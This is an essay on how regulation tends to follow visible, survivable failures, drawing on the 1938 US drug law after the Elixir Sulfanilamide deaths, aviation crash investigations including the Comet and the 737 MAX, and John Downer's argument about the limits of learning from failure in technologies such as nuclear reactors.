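# Scandal-Driven Reform: How Far Institutional Control Depends on Visible, Survivable Failures

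## How reform follows failure, and what it needs in order to work

Scandal-driven reform is a change in law, oversight or practice in response to a publicly known failure. Much of the control over powerful organizations began this way. After the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on corporate accounts. Many aviation rules trace back to particular crashes. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a commonplace among scholars that new statutes follow "crises," "tragedies" or "scandals." In the usual account, which they take from the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg, a dramatic event shows what an unregulated market can do, the public gets angry, and elected officials respond. This "tragedy narrative" is the main rival to capture theory, in which the regulated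 industries end up steering the regulation.

It is plausible that institutional control improves mostly after harm. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the harm, understand it and survive it, and nothing guarantees that this will be true of the next failure. How much, then, does the success of institutional control depend on past failures having been visible, understandable and survivable?

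Reform after a failure takes several steps. Someone must notice the failure and recognize it as one. Investigators trace it to a cause, and legislators, regulators or the organization itself turn the finding into a rule or practice. The rule must then stay on the books, and someone must enforce it. The process can break at any step, and the break may be hard to see from outside, since a legislature that has misread the cause can still pass a law.

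### The elixir of 1937

Sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs, had been used safely as tablets and powder against streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history for the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how it came to be sold as a liquid. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance. Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. In early September Massengill began shipping the product as "Elixir Sulfanilamide," eventually sending out 633 shipments.

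Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* lists 71 adults and 34 children. The victims were ill for one to three weeks, in great pain, as their kidneys failed.

On October 11 doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA), as doctors were in the habit of doing. The surgeon Jack Fisher, writing for the American Council on Science and Health, points out that the AMA kept its own council on drugs because government regulation was so thin. The AMA's laboratory isolated the diethylene glycol, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard about the deaths on October 14, from a physician in New York. The first report came roughly five weeks after the first shipments, but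 finding the cause then took very little time.

The FDA then assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, and they recovered 234 gallons and a pint out of 240. *Commemorating the 80th Anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a talk on the law that followed, reports an estimate that more than 4,000 people could have died had patients drunk all of it. One South Carolina doctor told an inspector that he had given the medicine to five people and that none had died, when in fact four of his patients had. The inspector kept asking around and found a bottle with the doctor's label at a grave, where the family, following local custom, had left the dead man's medicines.

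The FDA could seize the drug only because it was misbranded. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. Ballentine notes that Massengill would have broken no law if it had called the product a "solution." The company paid a $26,000 fine.

The firm's owner and Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, also explained the failure differently. The owner said there had been no error in manufacture, which was true in the narrow sense that the plant had made exactly what the chemist specified. Campbell blamed a law that let companies sell untested drugs. His explanation prevailed, and he had it ready because he had been pressing for a new statute since 1933.

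### A bill that was already waiting

Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the first version of that statute on June 12, 1933, more than four years before anyone had heard of the elixir. Congress completed work on the final version on June 13, 1938, and President Roosevelt signed it on June 25. The best account of the intervening years is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939) by David Cavers, a law professor who helped write the original draft. He describes a war of attrition against drug makers, publishers who feared for their advertising revenue, and apple growers who did not want limits on the lead arsenate left on their fruit. He also says there was seldom any reason to doubt that some law would pass; the fight was over its contents.

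Cavers concedes that the earlier drafts might well not have prevented the deaths, though they would have given the FDA firmer grounds for seizure. In his view, the disaster's contribution was a new section on new drugs. Copeland introduced a bill to this effect in the short congressional session that autumn, and the Senate later passed it without debate. A fuller House version went into the final Act.

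Before 1938 a company could simply start selling a new medicine. Under the new section it had to apply to the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, and submit full reports of its safety investigations, the drug's composition, a description of how it was made, and the proposed label. The Secretary could refuse if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe. If he did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days, though he could extend that to 180. This was much weaker than a full licensing system, which Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted. Still, he describes the old FDA as a policing body that acted after the event, and the new section made it review drugs before they were sold. A reform that came out of a failure had set up anticipatory control, which acts on a predicted failure before it happens.

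The elixir poisonings advanced the provision that bore on them, but on the rest of the bill the lobbies did about as well as they had before. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which the reformers regarded as toothless. The apple growers were still delaying the bill in June, and they won a special procedure for challenging the FDA's regulations in court.

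How the deaths helped pass the bill is less clear than accounts of the tragedy suggest. Junod credits their "emotional horror" with pushing it through. Cavers, writing within months, complained that the public had no idea what Congress was doing, and that consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA five months after enactment to ask about the bill's progress. Both can be right if the public knew about the poisonings but not the bill, and if the pressure came mainly from legislators, officials and the women's organizations that had backed the bill all along. A rumor may have added to the pressure. Junod repeats, without vouching for it, a story from the papers of Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer. When the bill seemed to be stalling in the Senate, word spread that Shirley Temple might play a child victim in a film, and one of the last holdouts was heard cursing about it on the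 Senate floor.

### Why disasters open the way for laws

Political scientists have a standard account of this, in two parts. The first, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues summarize in *During Disaster* (2021), comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams. One carries problems that compete for attention, another carries proposed solutions, and the third is politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want, and what officials take the public mood to be. When the streams join, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and advocates can push their proposal through. On this account, the five-year-old bill was as necessary as the deaths, because without a ready proposal Congress would have had little to pass while it was still paying attention.

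Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for what gives a problem its push, but he was loose about what counted as one. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who has done the most with the idea, defined it more tightly. He describes a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a definable place or community, or reveals that such harm is possible, and policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same time. The elixir case meets all of these criteria.

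The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell in advance which events will have this effect, and many disasters change nothing. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which seize attention, only for rival camps to flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. Other disasters do lead to reform, much as in 1938. The oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* broke a long deadlock in Congress and produced the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programs. Both theories explain when laws pass much better than they explain whether the laws work.

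### What has to go right

The 1938 Act did well by that harder standard. It is still in force, though much amended, and Ballentine credits its new-drug section with sparing the United States the worst of thalidomide, the sedative that caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia. But *Path Dependency and the Rescuing of the Biomedical Research Enterprise* (2026) argues that Congress hastily wrote animal testing into the Act and that drug development has had to rely on it ever since, although animals predict human reactions poorly. Cavers's summary of the section mentions reports of safety investigations but not animals, so later practice is probably partly to blame.

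In 1937, the failure was visible and survivable, people diagnosed its cause correctly, and the future resembled the past closely enough for the lesson to apply. Similar cases that lacked one of these four conditions are not hard to find.

A failure is visible when people able to correct it learn about it and recognize it as a failure. Recognizing it can be harder than learning about it. Cavers mentions Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that diabetics could take in place of insulin. The weed itself was harmless, but taking it instead of insulin was deadly, and a death caused this way looked like a death from diabetes. The government prosecuted Banbar's producer and lost. Campbell listed other drugs, including dinitrophenol, that were killing or blinding people as he spoke. Those injuries accumulated slowly and in many places, and they had not got his bill passed.

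Reformers can misdiagnose a failure even when it is widely known. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress again took up a pending bill, and the best-known provision of the resulting Drug Amendments required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who concluded that the amendments would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. The strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage was not in common use, and a trial of ordinary size might have missed the harm to newborns. Cato is critical of drug regulation, but this argument is specific and does not depend on the amendments being a bad idea on other grounds.

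Whether a reform works also depends on how closely the next failure resembles the last. Diethylene glycol continued to kill people. *Cough Syrups* (2023) describes at least 80 deaths in Haiti in 1995 and 1996 from a fever syrup in which the poison had contaminated the glycerin, a normal ingredient. Massengill had chosen its solvent on purpose, so a review of the formula would have caught the mistake, but such a review cannot detect a contaminated ingredient when the formula itself is sound. The FDA issued guidance on testing glycerin in 2007, after another mass poisoning, in Panama. In 2022 more than 300 children, most of them under five, died after taking contaminated syrups in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia, according to *Global and National Actions to Prevent Trade in Substandard and Adulterated Medicines* (2025). Part of the explanation is that an American statute does not bind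 a factory on another continent.

A failure is survivable, in the sense used here, if the institution or society that must learn from it still exists and can still act, whatever the victims suffered. A plane crash may kill everyone on board, but the investigators, airlines, manufacturers and regulators are all at work the next morning. It is grim that the system learns from other people's deaths, but most of the argument about learning from failure depends on this distinction between the victims and the system. The 1937 poisoning killed more than a hundred people but left the AMA, the FDA and Congress untouched. The poison also came in bottles, with shipping records and a little time to trace them. A failure that spread faster than inspectors could follow, or that disabled the inspectors, would have been harder to contain and to learn from.

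People disagree over how far the elixir case generalizes. The hopeful view points to aviation, where decades of investigated crashes made flying safe. A more guarded view builds on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's account of error-controlled regulation, which acts only after something has gone wrong. On this view, such regulation works only where failures are survivable and frequent enough to learn from. The law professor Roberta Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law* argues that financial laws passed in a crisis rest on little information, fit the problem badly and are very hard to undo. John Coffee, also a law professor, sees a "regulatory sine curve," in which reform passes after a crisis and weakens as attention fades. Advocates of anticipatory control think that near misses, tests and risk models can teach the same lessons without the deaths. Skeptics of the whole record answer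 that intrusions and frauds can stay hidden for years, so the known failures may be a poor sample of all failures. On artificial intelligence, some expect warning shots, which are failures serious enough to prompt action and mild enough to leave time for it. Others fear that the first serious failure could be sudden, hidden or impossible to reverse.

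## The case for learning by failure: how flying became safe

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general case for learning from failure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that taking risks makes life safer and that avoiding change is itself dangerous. He contrasted ordinary trial and error with what he called "trial without error," in which nobody may try a thing until its makers have shown that it will do no harm.

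Wildavsky argued against the second way because nobody can list in advance everything that will go wrong with a new machine or medicine. Some dangers appear only in use. If people introduce the thing on a small scale and watch it, they can find those dangers while they are still small, and engineers can fix faults they know exist. A rule against all error therefore blocks the experience that leads to safer designs. According to a profile by Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky credited trial and error with most improvements in medicine, public health and manufactured goods. He also warned that if a government bans a chemical with very low toxicity and a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one they know much less about.

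Wildavsky also argued that money spent on a predicted danger is not available for the danger nobody predicted. He usually preferred what he called resilience, a general capacity to recover from whatever happens, and he counted wealth as part of it. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of anticipation, his word for anticipatory control, as "a mode of control by a central mind." Such control depends on predicting dangers correctly. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but it is hard to tell in advance which harms will be large. His argument looks best in commercial flying, although critics regard aviation as a special case.

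### From wreckage to rule

When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft take part. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a country that lost many citizens may also take part, through an expert who can visit the site, see the factual information and receive the final report. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, requires any proceedings over blame or liability to be separate. The separation is needed because a mechanic who expects investigators to pass his words to a prosecutor will tell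 them less.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. Congress made it independent of the transport department in the 1970s so that it could criticize the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Investigators first secure the evidence, including the wreckage, flight recorders, maintenance records and any survivors' accounts. The board then votes on a probable cause and issues recommendations. It cannot enforce them, but the FAA must answer them and can order a fix through an airworthiness directive, which is binding for every American-registered aircraft of the affected type. Regulators elsewhere usually adopt the directive as well.

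Making safety changes compulsory matters because airlines do not reliably copy one another. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) mentions that British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995 and that Air France did not make them. Investigators discovered this after an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000.

Countries completed only 63 percent of the reports they owed under the convention for accidents from 2019 to 2023, according to the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association, or IATA (2026). Completion ranged from 19 percent in Africa to 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, the group of former Soviet republics. Yet airlines in the Commonwealth have about twice the world's average accident rate, while North Asia, which completed 67 percent, has the lowest accident rate of any region. Finishing the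 report evidently isn't enough if nobody acts on it, though the regional numbers are small and the regions differ in many other ways.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service on May 2, 1952. It cruised at about twice the height of existing airliners, so its cabin had to hold a pressure difference about 50 percent greater than usual. British rules required a proof test at 1.33 times the working pressure, but de Havilland knew that it was going beyond anyone's experience and tested to twice the working pressure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland, the certifying board and other experts believed that a cabin undamaged by such a test would not fail from fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads.

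In 1953, as regulators began to worry about fatigue in pressurized cabins, the company pressurized its test section about 16,000 more times before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The Comet's planned life was 10,000 flights, so the engineers took the result as proof of an ample margin.

By then a Comet had broken up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and an Indian court had blamed the storm. On January 10, 1954, another broke up in good weather near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while de Havilland made changes "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested." FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* lists these possibilities as flutter of the control surfaces, gusts, engine fire, a broken turbine blade and fatigue in the wing, but nobody thought of fatigue in the cabin. Service resumed on March 23, and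 sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

Britain withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators put a whole Comet into a water tank and repeatedly pressurized its cabin to imitate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights, and after 1,830 more cycles in the tank its cabin burst at a window corner. Searchers used this result to work out where the matching part of the Elba wreck should have fallen. They recovered it within hours of moving to the new area, and it showed signs of metal fatigue. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurized flights.

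The company's own test had been misleading because it used the same section of cabin for strength and fatigue testing. Pressurizing the section to twice its working pressure had hardened the metal around the window corners, so it resisted fatigue far better than the metal in any Comet that carried passengers. The extra precaution had hidden the flaw, which illustrates Wildavsky's point well. In July 1956 a revised British requirement said that fatigue tests must use a complete cabin that had not been through earlier strength tests. That rule would probably not have been written before 1954. It was also a form of anticipatory control, since later British airliners had to pass the test before carrying passengers, but the content of the test came from trial and error.

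Unlike a modern Annex 13 investigation, the court of inquiry considered blame, and it found that nobody had been negligent. Even so, the Comet did not return to airline service for four years, and de Havilland lost the market to other manufacturers. Passengers fared better than the company, since if governments had responded to the Elba crash by forbidding jets until engineers fully understood fatigue, people would have kept flying on aircraft with piston engines, which failed much more often.

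### A collision over the Grand Canyon

The next reform took longer, although the remedy was easier to see. On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying under visual rules, which left each crew to look out for other traffic. According to Lesley Kennedy at History.com, the TWA captain asked to climb, was refused because of the United flight, and then got permission to fly 1,000 feet above the weather. He knew the other aircraft was near, but nobody told the United captain about the change.

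Air traffic had more than doubled since the war, and the government had done little about the danger of collisions. After this one it spent nearly $250 million on modernizing air traffic control, according to HistoryNet, but a new regulator took two more years. As with the drug law of 1938, the work had started before the disaster. President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis to study the country's aviation facilities in February 1956, and House hearings on the federal role in aviation also began before the collision, according to an FAA chronology (2022). Curtis proposed an independent agency in May 1957. Congress did not act until the following year, after two more collisions, both between military and civil aircraft. Eisenhower asked for quick passage in June 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on August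 23. *Air Law*, a note on the Act in the *Michigan Law Review*, says it took "several major air tragedies" to awaken Congress. The delay had little to do with diagnosing the problem, which was obvious. Unified control of the sky required a statute, and the military had to accept a civilian authority.

### Crews that did not speak up

By the 1970s airframes and engines had become reliable enough that crew errors stood out. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that they didn't notice the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades, and 101 people died. In 1977, on Tenerife in the Canary Islands, a KLM captain began his takeoff in fog while a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear, but the captain dismissed the question. The collision killed 583 people and remains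 the deadliest accident in aviation history. The following year a United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour, working on a landing-gear problem, until the engines ran out of fuel and the plane crashed, killing ten people. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain act.

After Portland, the NTSB recommended that airlines train crews in what it called flightdeck resource management, which meant teaching captains to invite advice and junior crew to press their concerns. Investigators could instead have attributed all three accidents to pilot error and stopped there. NASA brought researchers and airlines together to discuss the subject in 1979, and United began its own program in the early 1980s. The FAA made the training compulsory for the large airlines only in the 1990s. Gaps remained even then. Haunschild and Sullivan describe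 a Southwest accident from that decade in which one of the six listed causes was the airline's failure to train all its crew members together.

It is harder to show that the training works than to show that a window is strong enough. Its supporters' favorite example is United Flight 232, which lost its hydraulic controls in 1989. The crew, with help from an off-duty instructor, used engine thrust to steer the plane to a runway in Iowa, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain credited the training. But this is one case, and accidents are now so rare that it is nearly impossible to measure any single program's effect on them.

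### The accident record

American airlines in 1929 are usually said to have had about one fatal accident per million miles flown. At that rate, a traveler could expect one in about 200 round trips between New York and San Francisco. Later statistics mostly give accidents per departure, because most accidents happen during takeoff or landing. The rates Haunschild and Sullivan reprint for 1957 to 1960 include 24.8 accidents per million departures at American Airlines, 40.3 at Pan Am and 10.9 at Delta. For 1981 to 1986, the same airlines had rates of 3.8, 6.1 and 1.6. These rates include nonfatal accidents.

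IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board. All these figures were worse than the 2021 to 2025 average, but two accidents, an Air India crash and a collision near Washington, accounted for more than three quarters of the deaths. Fatal accidents have become rarer over the longer term, falling by IATA's count from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025.

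The sources define accidents differently, so an exact ratio between Pan Am in 1957 and the world in 2025 would mean little, but flying has clearly become safer. It is less clear that the rate of all accidents is still falling. The ten-year average in the full safety report from IATA (2026) is 1.31 accidents per million flights, almost exactly the figure for 2025. IATA notes that it has not adjusted its $1 million damage threshold since 2005, so inflation keeps bringing milder accidents into the count.

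The fact that flying became safer does not prove that people learned from crashes. Jet engines, radar and flight simulators arrived in the same decades, and airlines would have bought some of that equipment even if there had been no accidents.

### Do organizations learn from their own failures?

Haunschild and Sullivan tried to isolate the effect of learning by comparing airlines. They studied all 310 US commercial airlines operating between 1983 and 1997 and sorted the causes of their 1,346 accidents and incidents into 23 categories. For each airline they computed an index of variety, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores zero, and one with four causes in equal shares scores about 1.39. They then tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years, with recent events weighted more heavily,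 predicted its current rate of accidents and incidents. They controlled for its size, age, profits and several other factors.

Airlines learned more from varied failures than from similar ones. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures, and an airline whose past events were one standard deviation more varied could expect 1.66 fewer. Repeated failures of the same kind helped only when each accident had a single cause. An executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might help. His airline had one accident because a pilot took off without de-icing and another because mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines. When the airline looked for what the two had in common, it found a culture that valued on-time departures above almost everything else.

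The biggest carriers did not see this benefit, however. They improved as the whole industry accumulated miles, perhaps because they learned from other airlines' accidents or from new regulation, or perhaps only because they bought better aircraft.

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai asked a similar question about the space industry in *Failing to Learn* (2010). They chose orbital launches because failures there are fairly common and hard to hide. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They estimated that an organization's past failures reduced the chance that a launch would fail, while its past successes had little effect. According to strategy+business' summary of the results, *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations still had 89 percent of what they had learned from failures a year later, against 34 percent of what they had learned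 from successes. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) illustrates this with two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and little investigation followed. Columbia, launched in January 2003, lost a piece in the same way and broke up with seven people on board. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

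The usual way of measuring learning from failure can show learning where none occurred. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 percent chance of failing, so there was no learning to detect. They then ran the standard analysis, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of successes and failures, and past failures appeared to significantly reduce the chance of another. This happens because, if the record is divided after every failure, each piece is a run of successes that ends in a failure. Within each piece, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and the risk seems to drop back whenever the failure count rises by one. In simulations like this, a result that should look significant 5 percent of the time did so about half the time.

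Bennett and Snyder list both the airline study and the launch study among those that use this kind of model, though they did not rerun either. The launch study looks more vulnerable to the problem because it uses running totals of successes and failures directly. The airline study's main finding may hold up, since the study uses a three-year window and the finding concerns the variety of causes. When Bennett and Snyder applied a corrected method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure. That fits the field research they cite, in which learning from failure is the exception. Executives told the management scholar Amy Edmondson that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of failures in their organizations truly deserved blame, but that 70 to 90 percent were treated as if they did.

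So the traced chains are better evidence than the regressions. In each, the lesson went into a rule or a training program that reached the whole industry, and the process did not depend on how well the airline that crashed reflected on its failure.

### The 737 MAX

Decades after the Comet, with this whole system in place, a single flaw again caused two crashes. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft was a 737 MAX, the newest version of Boeing's best-selling airliner. To make it handle like older 737s, Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and on this flight the sensor was wrong. MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilot manuals, pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

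The diagnosis was quick by historical standards. Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews how to recognize the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tail. Indonesian investigators described the false sensor readings in a preliminary report in November, and Boeing began developing new software while the aircraft kept flying. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House committee made public a year later, estimated that without a fix the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Officials judged that the warning to pilots would be enough until the software was ready.

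On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. A sensor had failed again. The crew switched off the motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that adjusts the tail, and they switched the power back on. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on March 13. The MAX did not carry passengers in the United States again until after November 2020, when the FAA approved simulator training for pilots and new software that compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

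The industry did find the flaw and remove it, as a defender of trial and error can fairly point out. But 132 days passed between the crashes, and for most of that time Boeing and the FAA knew roughly what had gone wrong. They let the planes keep carrying passengers on a guess about the remedy, much as the airline had put its grounded Comets back into service after Elba on a guess about the cause.

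Learning by failure works only if the correction comes before the next failure of the same kind, and nothing guarantees that it will. Much depends on whether anyone is willing to ground the aircraft while investigators work. The cost of grounding is immediate and certain (the MAX grounding cost Boeing some $20 billion), whereas a second crash is only a possibility. Wildavsky's argument also assumes that the trials are small. There were only about twenty of the original Comets, but by March 2019 airlines were flying nearly 400 of the MAX, because Boeing had been delivering them for well over a year before the first one crashed.

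## The case that success depends on failures that can be survived and repeated

John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, agrees with Wildavsky that crashes made flying safe, but he doubts that the method works for much else. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) he describes a manager in Chinese infrastructure who told a forum on nuclear energy that good engineering and management had made air travel safe and would do the same for reactors. Downer thinks the manager misunderstood how flying became safe. Thousands of nearly identical airliners flew for decades, some crashed, and manufacturers changed the basic design very little except to fix the problems that the crashes had revealed. Few other dangerous technologies, and certainly not reactors, have a history like that.

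### What testing can and cannot show

An army can work out how reliable its rifles are by counting how often they have jammed. Regulators cannot do this with a new airliner or reactor because they have to judge its safety before anyone uses it, so they rely on tests and calculations instead. The FAA expects each safety-critical system on a new airliner to run for more than a billion flight-hours, on average, before it fails. Downer cites a calculation by the computer scientist John Rushby that demonstrating this would require running a single test system for over 114,000 years without failure, or a thousand copies side by side for 114 years.

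Even a billion-hour test without a failure would not prove that a system meets the FAA's standard. If a system fails at random, once every *M* hours on average, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*t*/*M*). A system that failed every half-billion hours on average, twice as often as the FAA allows, would therefore pass the test about 14 percent of the time.

Engineers get around the problem by testing parts separately and multiplying the results. If each of two parts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and the aircraft needs only one of them, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. Each part then needs only a level of reliability that laboratory tests can check. But the multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, and Downer argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that such calculations give imperfect predictions. Birds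 fly in flocks, for example, so a bird in one engine makes a bird in the other more likely, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. Small departures from independence have large effects. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both parts, the chance of losing both is about 1 in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

Tests have a similar weakness, because a test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. To find out whether an engine can survive bird strikes, testers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and engineers still argue about which species to fire, how many and how fast. De Havilland ran into this problem with the Comet, when its strength test hardened the same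 metal that it later tested for fatigue.

Imperfect tests are good enough for most engineering. Downer quotes and accepts the historian Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time," but his argument concerns extreme reliability. He explains it most simply in an article for general readers, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To build a system that works 99.99 percent of the time, engineers have to anticipate whatever goes wrong about once in 10,000 hours. For 99.999 percent, they have to anticipate what goes wrong once in 100,000 hours, and each further nine makes the relevant events ten times rarer. Long before the target reaches one failure in a billion hours, the most likely cause of failure is something that nobody thought to test.

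### How airliners became reliable anyway

By this reasoning the FAA's forecasts should be worthless, yet they have mostly been right. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that a person who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash. He explains this by arguing that the FAA doesn't really forecast from tests. In practice its staff do what the army does with its rifles. They look at how earlier aircraft have performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will not make things worse, and assume that the new type will do about as well.

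They can do this because manufacturers are unusually conservative. Downer calls this design stability, a deep reluctance to adopt a new shape, material or control system until others have tried it thoroughly. Fly-by-wire controls, which use electronic signals, and light composite materials both promised large fuel savings, yet manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used them for decades.

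Design stability makes an aircraft's reliability predictable but doesn't improve it. To improve reliability, the industry needs what Downer, borrowing Constant's term, calls recursive practice. Investigators find out why an aircraft failed, engineers apply the findings to the next design, and airlines fly that design until it fails in some new way. Boeing collects such findings in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner.

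Recursive practice works much better if designs are stable. Most of what engineers learn from a crash is narrow, such as how metal fatigues around one arrangement of rivets, and loses its value once the design changes much. Manufacturers who want to keep using these lessons therefore have to stay close to the same design, even when a different aircraft would be faster or cheaper to run.

The amount of flying also matters. If the 38.7 million flights that IATA counted in 2025 averaged two hours, airlines now fly a billion hours about every 13 years. The roughly 400 power reactors that the world had before the Fukushima accident in 2011 would have to run nonstop for about 285 years to reach a billion hours.

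### Concorde and the reactors

Downer uses Concorde, the supersonic airliner, to show what happens when designers abandon the familiar aircraft design. It needed a new wing shape, special heat-resistant alloys and a movable nose so that the pilots could see the runway. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had one serious accident, the crash near Paris in 2000. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, compared with some 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. Downer puts Concorde's reliability an order of magnitude below that of conventional airliners, and he concludes that regulators should have refused to approve it.

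Concorde was probably less safe than other airliners, but one crash is too little evidence to say precisely how much less. An airliner that averaged one fatal accident per million flights would still have about a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. Concorde's Soviet counterpart, the Tupolev Tu-144, was probably less safe than other airliners too. It made only 55 passenger flights and crashed twice, though never with paying passengers aboard.

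Reactors are closer to Concorde than to the 737. They come in several basic types, each type has changed greatly between generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts repeatedly stressed that those designs had little bearing on the safety of plants elsewhere. Downer points out that if an accident at one reactor is weak evidence about the others, then so are the years in which that reactor ran without one.

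Downer accepts that nuclear engineers learn from accidents, and he thinks anyone is unlikely to design another plant with all its backup generators underground. But the lessons are fewer than in aviation, and each applies to fewer machines. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which the FAA only appears to do. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he extends his doubts to other technologies that must not fail, including deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence.

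### Two accidents to Boeing 737s

In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof on a flight between two Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. In *Anatomy of a disaster* (2010), Downer uses the accident to argue that not every failure implies an error that somebody could have foreseen. The metal had fatigued through a combination of a particular rivet arrangement, imperfections in manufacture and unusually moist, salty air. Downer calls such a case an "epistemic accident," or in his later work a "rational accident," because it comes from a belief that was reasonable on the evidence but wrong.

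The NTSB blamed the airline, whose maintenance program had missed the damage. That is compatible with Downer's account, since better inspection might have saved the aircraft even if Boeing's engineers could not have predicted the problem when they designed it. If Downer is right, the industry cannot prevent every accident of this sort by working harder at the design stage, and the best it can do is keep each one from happening again.

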